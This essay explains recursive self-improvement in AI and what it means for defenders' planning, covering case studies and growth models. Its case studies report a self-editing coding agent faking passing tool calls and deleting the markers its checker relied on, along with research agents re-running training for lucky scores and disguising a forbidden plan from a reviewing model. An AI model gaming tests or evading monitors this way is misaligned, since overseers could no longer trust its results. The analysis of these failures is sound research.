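# Self-improving AI systems and how defenders can prepare for them

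## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of its history. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, says this changed because current systems can write programs, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently over long periods. AI companies now use such systems in their own research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "led" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

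Self-improving AI matters most in practice to defenders, the people who secure software, laboratories and public infrastructure or oversee AI systems. Their work takes months or years. If AI speeds up its own development, abilities that an attacker could use will arrive sooner than past experience suggests, and their timing will be harder to predict.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and the better machine could do the same again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence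 explosion", in which machine capabilities would rise at an ever faster rate.

That conclusion needs a premise that the passage leaves out. The early steps establish that a better machine is possible, but not that the next improvement will be as large as the last or come as soon, because the better designer may also face a harder design problem. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise in 2010 as the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists it alongside some two dozen other formulations. Whether the thesis is true depends on how much research actually improves when researchers do, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

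Good also started his argument with a machine that outperforms people at everything, but feedback can begin well before that point. For example, a system that is worse than a skilled scientist at choosing problems can still write the scientist's code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", described a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite its own design, unlike Good's machine, which designs other machines. He expected the larger consequences only once the program had reached general intelligence. His definition also included a test that is still useful. As *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts it, the improvement has to expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. A chess program that plays better after training fails this test, because playing better chess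 doesn't make it any better at training chess programs.

### What the "self" refers to

People use the same phrase for at least three arrangements, and what changes is different in each.

One form of self-improvement is a program editing its own code. In STOP, an experiment that *Dalek* (2026) summarises, researchers wrote an "improver" that uses a language model to rewrite other programs so that they score higher, then gave the improver its own code to rewrite. Results got better over successive rounds with GPT-4 and worse with weaker models. The experiment changed only the code around the language model, not the model itself.

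Another is a model that learns from its own output. The model produces answers or training examples, and its next version trains on them. Progress tends to stall. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that models revising their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that models often can't correct their reasoning without some outside check. Training each generation on text from the one before can also lead to model collapse, in which the data becomes less varied and quality falls. The loop works better where something outside the model can mark an answer right or wrong, which is why Salvaggio links recent gains in coding and mathematics to training on automatically checkable problems. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make the general point, in a line Salvaggio quotes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that every such loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human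 judgment".

The third arrangement, in which a fleet of AI agents helps a company build its next model, matters most to defenders. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this came about at one laboratory. People wrote the code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files. "Self" is a loose word for this arrangement, because the model that helps isn't the model that gets better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts this and uses the word only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and one could equally say "auto-improvement". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It also cautions that a growing AI share of the work does not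 by itself show that such a cycle exists, which is easy to forget when companies publish figures for AI-written code.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" sense, in which an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound (Cunningham records both). Much public disagreement comes from mixing up these two senses. Someone can doubt that the first will ever happen and still think the second has begun.

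### How far along today's systems are

Claims of self-improvement vary widely in strength, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts them by the evidence they need. A sound before-and-after test is enough to show that a single change helped. Showing that a successor benefited also requires evidence that the successor inherited the change, uses it and still has the gain. Showing that a system has become better at improving requires comparing its new method of improvement with the old one under equal conditions, and ruling out extra computing power or a better starting point as the cause.

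A robotics experiment in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows that an AI system can improve its output without improving its method of revision. An AI coding agent wrote control programs for a simulated robot and revised them over several rounds. On test layouts whose results the agent never saw, the revised program beat a fresh rewrite in 26 of 34 rounds, with an average lead of 15 percentage points. A small follow-up, with only three campaigns, traced most of that lead to starting from the previous version. The programs kept gains from earlier versions, but the agent's way of revising them stayed the same, and the paper doesn't claim that it improved.

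*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions posted on 10 September 2026, turns differences of this kind into a scale. It has five stages, which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes as follows:

- Stage 1: the AI system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
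- Stage 2: the system begins to choose how to upgrade itself.
- Stages 3 and 4: the system determines what new information or experience it must acquire, and adapts to changes after its release.
- Stage 5: the system persistently refines the methods by which AI improves.

For an AI system to improve itself, the improvement must outlast the task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot correcting one of its answers does not count as self-improvement.

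Today's research systems seem to belong at stage 2. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one, A-Evolve-Training, which was given the task of improving a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Over four rounds it tried different training techniques and used the results to change its next experiments, and the model's scores rose modestly. The system did not choose its own goal. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Their finding is limited to disclosed systems, and laboratories don't have to publish what they run internally. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*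 (2015) provides an older and coarser scale. Almost everything in use counts on that scale as "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework. Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the "strong" kind, in which a system gets better at improving itself.

Some scientists think AI cannot reach the top of the scale. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a serious objection to stage 5, but a much weaker one to the claim that stage 2 systems make a laboratory faster. In the same article, Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford expects humans to hand over responsibility gradually,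 perhaps with no identifiable "last" model built by humans.

### What AI progress is made from

AI progress has four inputs, and knowing them makes Bentley's point about hardware easier to weigh. Computing power, or compute, means the chips that train and run models, and the buildings and electricity they need. Data is the material that models learn from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model. Research labour is the work of thinking up, coding, running and judging experiments.

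Better algorithms can substitute for compute. A passage that Willison (2026) posted on his weblog, written from Anthropic's point of view, calls such gains "compute multipliers". If a model took 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier would cut that to 25, or let the original 100 units train a model that would previously have needed 400. Successive gains multiply, so a fourfold gain followed by a twofold gain makes an eightfold gain. The passage also predicts that Claude will find multipliers entirely by itself, which should be weighed as a company's expectation about its own product.

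AI systems can supply research labour, which can produce better algorithms. They can also supply some data, though model collapse limits this. They can do least to increase compute in the short run, because factories and power stations take years to build and testing new algorithms uses up some of the existing supply.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and something outside the loop has to supply variety and a signal of what counts as better. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. If one draws the boundary around everything the loop depends on, the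 "self" is a company rather than a model, with staff who choose the goals and judge the results, and data centres that somebody has to build and pay for.

If that is right, there is little reason to expect a lone program to race away overnight, and overseers can work through a company's managers, budgets and legal address. Speed is still a concern, though. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this larger unit, the whole research and development system including its people. In that model, the outcome depends on how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and how long a gain takes to return as faster research. People can stay heavily involved without weakening the feedback much, provided they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. Defenders face the same scheduling problem whether a company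 builds each model faster than the last or a program rewrites itself.

### The terms that measurements use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks let people compare models, but they favour problems with answers that a computer can check, which is one of Salvaggio's complaints about the evidence for self-improvement. Also, once a model reaches the top score, the benchmark can't measure further progress. A capabilities index partly addresses these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one called the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

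A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a two-hour time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The time horizon indicates how big a job one can hand over to the model, and the same model has a shorter one at an 80 per cent success rate.

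Anyone can download and run the parameters (also called weights) of an open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw the model after releasing it or see what people do with it. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse them.

### The defenders' problem

A defence takes time to build, and it has to be working by the time attackers obtain the capability it guards against. Nobody knows when that capability will first appear, and attackers obtain it some time later.

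In an example with invented numbers, a defence such as replacing vulnerable software across a hospital system takes 18 months, and attackers get the relevant capability six months after a laboratory first has it. To finish in time, defenders must start a year before the laboratory has the capability, when there is little evidence that it is coming and the spending is hard to justify. If the capability arrives a year earlier than expected, a team that planned perfectly for the old date will finish a year late. Self-improvement makes this problem worse by bringing the arrival date forward and making past trends a poorer guide to it. The six-month gap is the defenders' lead time, but they have less if they don't learn of the capability as soon as the laboratory has it.

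How much lead time defenders have depends on the adversary. An outsider who wants to use a model, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, usually has to wait until the developer sells access, thieves copy the weights, or someone releases an open-weight model that is about as good.

The other kind is a model that acts against its instructions. It doesn't have to obtain anything, because it can use its abilities from the first day its developer runs it inside the company. That is often before the public has heard of the model, and the 18-month defence would have to start 18 months before that day. Research agents that help build new models are in an especially sensitive position, because they have what Sarma and colleagues call insider-level access to a laboratory's code, data and models. An outsider who took control of one could subtly influence the systems the laboratory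 builds next.

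## How AI systems take part in improving AI today

Most systems that improve AI today repeatedly propose a change, implement it, test it, and keep or discard it. How much this loop can improve AI depends on what it is allowed to change, how the results are evaluated, and what its designers have made inaccessible to it.

### From proof to testing

An early design was also the strictest. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its designers also supply axioms, statements that the searcher may take as true, about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the goal. The goal is a number called utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect from the present step $t$ to the end of its life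 at step $T$:

$$u = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might behave. The searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the program unchanged. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

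Leaving the program alone includes the option of searching further and finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite passes this comparison only if it is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted changes globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

But the machine must reject any rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. A real machine, with limited time and memory, would also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long.

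For today's AI systems the obstacle is more basic, because nobody knows how to prove that a change to a language model's tools will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent if it was tuned for a different setup, even though such a tool seems bound to help. The paper therefore replaces the proof with a trial on a benchmark. Researchers can run such a trial on any change that produces working code, but a good result on 60 tasks doesn't guarantee a good result on another 60.

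### A coding agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets the model act. That code provides one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system can rewrite the code, but the model's parameters stay frozen. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, each iteration goes as follows:

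1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
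5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can therefore score worse than its parent and still stay in the archive. This was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

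Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human engineer might have made the same changes. For example, one agent had an editing tool that overwrote whole files, and replaced it with one that could swap a single passage. Another change made the agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best result.

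Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that the system also met Yudkowsky's test of getting better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. To check, they ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept gaining. This supports their argument, but they never measured skill at self-modification separately from skill at the benchmark. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original code scoring 19.0 per cent and the evolved code 59.5 per cent.

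The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed, partly because searching for better rules would have taken far more computing power. Other systems keep fewer parts fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search factors in how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

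The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated on one of its tests. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out a fake tool call with invented results in which every test passed. The researchers set the system to fix this problem. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool, and a checker looked for those markers in the model's own prose, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call.

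Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by catching and removing some of the fake calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The fake calls continued, but the checker found nothing because the model had no markers to copy. The instructions had forbidden changes to the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent. They found that such gaming was more frequent when they left those functions visible.

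The agent that cheated had the highest score, so a fully automatic process would have favored it as a parent. Its descendants would have inherited code without the markers, making the test useless for them.

### Better code for Google's training runs

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs other than itself. A user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that scores candidate solutions. The system keeps a population of programs and has language models "mutate" the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The evaluator tests each mutated program, and only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the population (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Selection also preserves some variety, for instance in program length,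 so that the population doesn't fill up with near-copies of one solution.

AlphaEvolve has improved parts of Google's own AI infrastructure. It sped up a kernel, a small routine that chips run over and over, by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another routine used in language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling jobs in data centres recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. According to VentureBeat, AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to an upcoming chip, and human chip designers checked that the change was correct.

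These are the company's own figures, but unlike most evidence on self-improvement, they describe savings in production. They also show that a gain in one component can be much smaller when measured across the whole system. If a 23 per cent speedup of the kernel saved 1 per cent of training time, the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved little more than 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

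Saving engineers' time may do more to speed up the loop. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But people still have to define the problem, which can be slow. In the mathematical projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) examines, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

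### Four rounds of training a 30-billion-parameter model

A-Evolve-Training, a system from Amazon, changes the recipe for post-training, the stage that adapts a general base model to particular tasks. The recipe includes the mix of training data, the training schedule and the code that prepares the data. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) applied the system to a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model in a public contest on logic puzzles.

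A single run at this size could take weeks. Much of the earlier work on automated research used models with about 124 million parameters, which train in minutes, so an agent could repeat a run enough times to average out random variation. The researchers first tried a team of specialised agents that passed unfinished work to one another, as people would. This failed because accidental differences accumulated along with the intended changes, making results impossible to compare.

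In the design that worked, eight identical agents start each round from the same workspace, which people have checked. One reruns the baseline to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explore a different kind of change. A planning agent then reads a summary of the results and rewrites the instructions for the next round, but it can't alter the workspace or the rules that govern its own work. The instructions accumulate what the system learns, including a list of approaches that aren't worth trying again.

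The system had two scores to go by. One came from an internal test and the other from the contest's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had 0.87, and the system finished eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

In round 3, the agents focused on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. For round 4, the planning agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and the agents found some.

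Shi and colleagues' claim that this was a discovery, because the system had changed what it counted as evidence, seems too strong. People had already decided which measure to trust when they wrote the fixed rules, which instructed the planning agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent applied those rules well. The system also checked the leaderboard between rounds, so 0.86 isn't a result on an untouched test, and the final gain of 0.01 could be partly chance. These results come from one campaign that nobody has repeated. The researchers have also run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without a human result for comparison, those runs show only that the loop works at those sizes.

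### Inside the laboratories

AI companies use general-purpose models in the same way, with people choosing the goals. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

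Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world gain in training speed, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Google's production code presumably had much less room for improvement when AlphaEvolve found its 1 per cent gain. The result is useful for comparing models on the same task, and that comparison shows a large improvement in under a year.

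Anthropic has also tried automating research on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and Anthropic notes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

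A larger study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. It covered ten known faults, including deception, inventing facts and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, choose a training method, and write a short paper describing it before seeing any result. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result where the other agents could see it.

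The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each one it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so zero improvement on just one benchmark made the overall score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

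The agents found working methods for all ten faults. The top methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the 28 human researchers could only submit ideas, which they had up to eight hours to develop and could not revise after seeing results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

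They also ran an experiment that comes closer to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same automated audit that produced these scores, so the 65 per cent is probably inflated.

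In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

The announcement relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and the work it describes as "under human direction" involved a lot of human help. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. That figure covers the months before the announcement, so the newest models may need less help. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to continue or pause training, as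 they did after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

### Research questions that come without a score

In every task so far, the agent had either a number to improve or a researcher close by to correct it. It had neither in the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call their method a "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

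Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge work harshly when it answers their question differently. Even so, the comparison with Anthropic's April study is useful. Agents in both studies worked on an open problem and designed their own experiments, but those in the April study could check at any time how much of the gap they had closed. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge for themselves whether an approach was working.

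Anthropic tested this kind of judgement directly, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor decision. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the second model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. These results suggest that models are getting better at correcting bad decisions, but would often replace good decisions with worse ones.

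Automatic scoring can make up for an agent's weak judgement. If a machine can test an idea in half an hour, an agent can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the best without knowing in advance which were promising. If each test takes months or needs an expert's review, the agent can try only a few ideas, so more of them have to be good. But a score is not enough by itself. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), two language models trained on their own experience over ten rounds. They improved substantially on two benchmarks of interactive tasks, but their results changed little on a third, which tested answering questions by searching, because the training had little behaviour left to improve there.

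### When the score is a poor stand-in for the goal

A self-improvement loop improves whatever its test measures. If the test omits something that matters, the loop can make it worse without lowering the score, and the next version may inherit the damage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that optimising for a benchmark that ignores safety could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations.

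The August study shows how easily such damage goes undetected. Its evaluator checked whether new training methods had harmed general abilities, including the ability to follow precise instructions. That ability fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten still passed the check, because 200 test questions were too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. The agents had not cheated, but their methods had improved the abilities that the evaluator measured well while weakening instruction-following, which it measured badly.

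A monitor that read the records afterwards found that agents had tried to cheat while developing 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent trained the same model again to get a higher score by chance, which can work when a test is noisy and only the best result counts. Other agents copied the benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would not recognize it. Repeated runs were the only form of cheating that brought an agent into the top three, and none of the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported as best involved cheating.

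Their precautions probably helped. The agents submitted a trained model to an evaluator they could not edit, whereas the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could delete markers that its test relied on. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because methods the agents optimised for a single benchmark did not generalise. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor's count leaves out any cheating it fails to detect.

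Better tests also take longer. Some alignment faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and detecting them reliably would take many such runs. An agent that can now try hundreds of methods in two days could try very few in the same time if each needed such tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

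## When improvements compound and when they fade

A self-improvement loop can keep improving AI for years without speeding up. Each better system makes the next round of research more productive, but each round also uses up some of the easier ideas. Progress accelerates only if the extra productivity outweighs the extra difficulty. Economists have a standard way of comparing the two.

### The growth equation

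Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, and $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it improves.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour.
- $\delta$ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its speed.
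- $\beta$ is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, a fourfold rise in $A$ halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model keeps slowing down. AI changes that by making labour depend on technology. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute that runs them, $C$, multiplied by how much work they get out of each unit of compute, which is $A$. Substituting $L = CA$ gives:

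$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute stays constant, only $A$ changes on the right-hand side. The strength of the feedback then depends on the exponent on $A$, the returns parameter $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is above 1 when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

In this version $A$ measures efficiency, not intelligence, so doubling it lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability on the same chips. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a real laboratory could also use its AI researchers to make AI more intelligent. The substitution assumes that people contribute nothing, which isn't true of any laboratory today.

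### Twelve months for the first doubling

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so that $r$ is 1.2. When $A$ doubles, the laboratory has twice as much AI labour, but because some work is duplicated, research speeds up by a factor of 1.62 instead of 2. Harder problems cut the growth rate by a factor of 1.41. The growth rate ends up 15 per cent higher, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.7 instead, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

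In general, each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before it. With constant compute and a first doubling of 12 months, the times are:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Sixth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
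| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 7.7 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling differs by less than four months between the slowest case and the fastest, and a noisy measurement could easily hide that difference.

The difference matters to a defender whose project takes 18 months. At $r = 1.2$, AI efficiency nearly triples during a project that begins at the start of the example and rises almost twelvefold during one that begins after five doublings. At $r = 0.8$, it wouldn't double during the later project.

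### The time for one trip round the loop

At $r = 1.2$, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. On a graph, the curve for $A$ passes every finite value as it climbs towards a vertical line at 7.7 years, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, because the model would stop applying first. He also shows that, even in theory, an asymptote is harder to get than the equation suggests.

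Part of the problem is the form of the equation. When growth depends on a power of $A$, anything faster than exponential has an asymptote, but other formulas behave differently. If the speed of improvement is some function $f(A)$, the time needed to reach infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\, dA$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. There is an asymptote only if this integral is finite. For $f(A) = A \log A$ it is infinite, so $A$ grows faster than any exponential but never reaches a vertical line. Ord suggests how such a formula could arise: $A$ might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. He accepts that few formulas fall into this gap between exponential growth and an asymptote.

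His more important correction concerns generation time, the time one cycle of improvement takes. A laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research, but the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. If every cycle takes at least three months, the laboratory can complete at most eight in two years. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, however large the gains are.

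An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. If the first trip takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into 24 months. But if the second trip takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit. Ord proves that an asymptote needs only that the generation times add up to a finite total and that $A$ grows without bound, so the gains per trip don't have to increase.

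The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of compounding improvement in 1985. Suppose AI systems work on doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. Those systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. In practice the doubling times can't keep halving, because nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in an hour.

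Software takes less time, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can still take three months or more. In the worked example, each doubling from the twelfth onwards takes less than three months, so a laboratory with three-month training runs would have to more than double efficiency with every new model to keep up with the equation. It could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much shorter the cycle can get. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the code around itself, take only seconds, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

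He considers a sequence of phases more plausible than a vertical line. Growth is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time can't fall further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. It finally levels off as $A$ approaches some limit, which could come from physics, the design of today's chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data.

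Measurements therefore cannot establish whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future path of $f(A)$ and of generation time, and a laboratory can observe only a short stretch. An $r$ above 1 this year is evidence of acceleration this year, but weaker evidence about later years.

### When compute holds research back

So far AI labour has been the only thing that research needs. In practice a laboratory has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas, and a million researchers with nothing to run experiments on would produce very little. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output $R$ is

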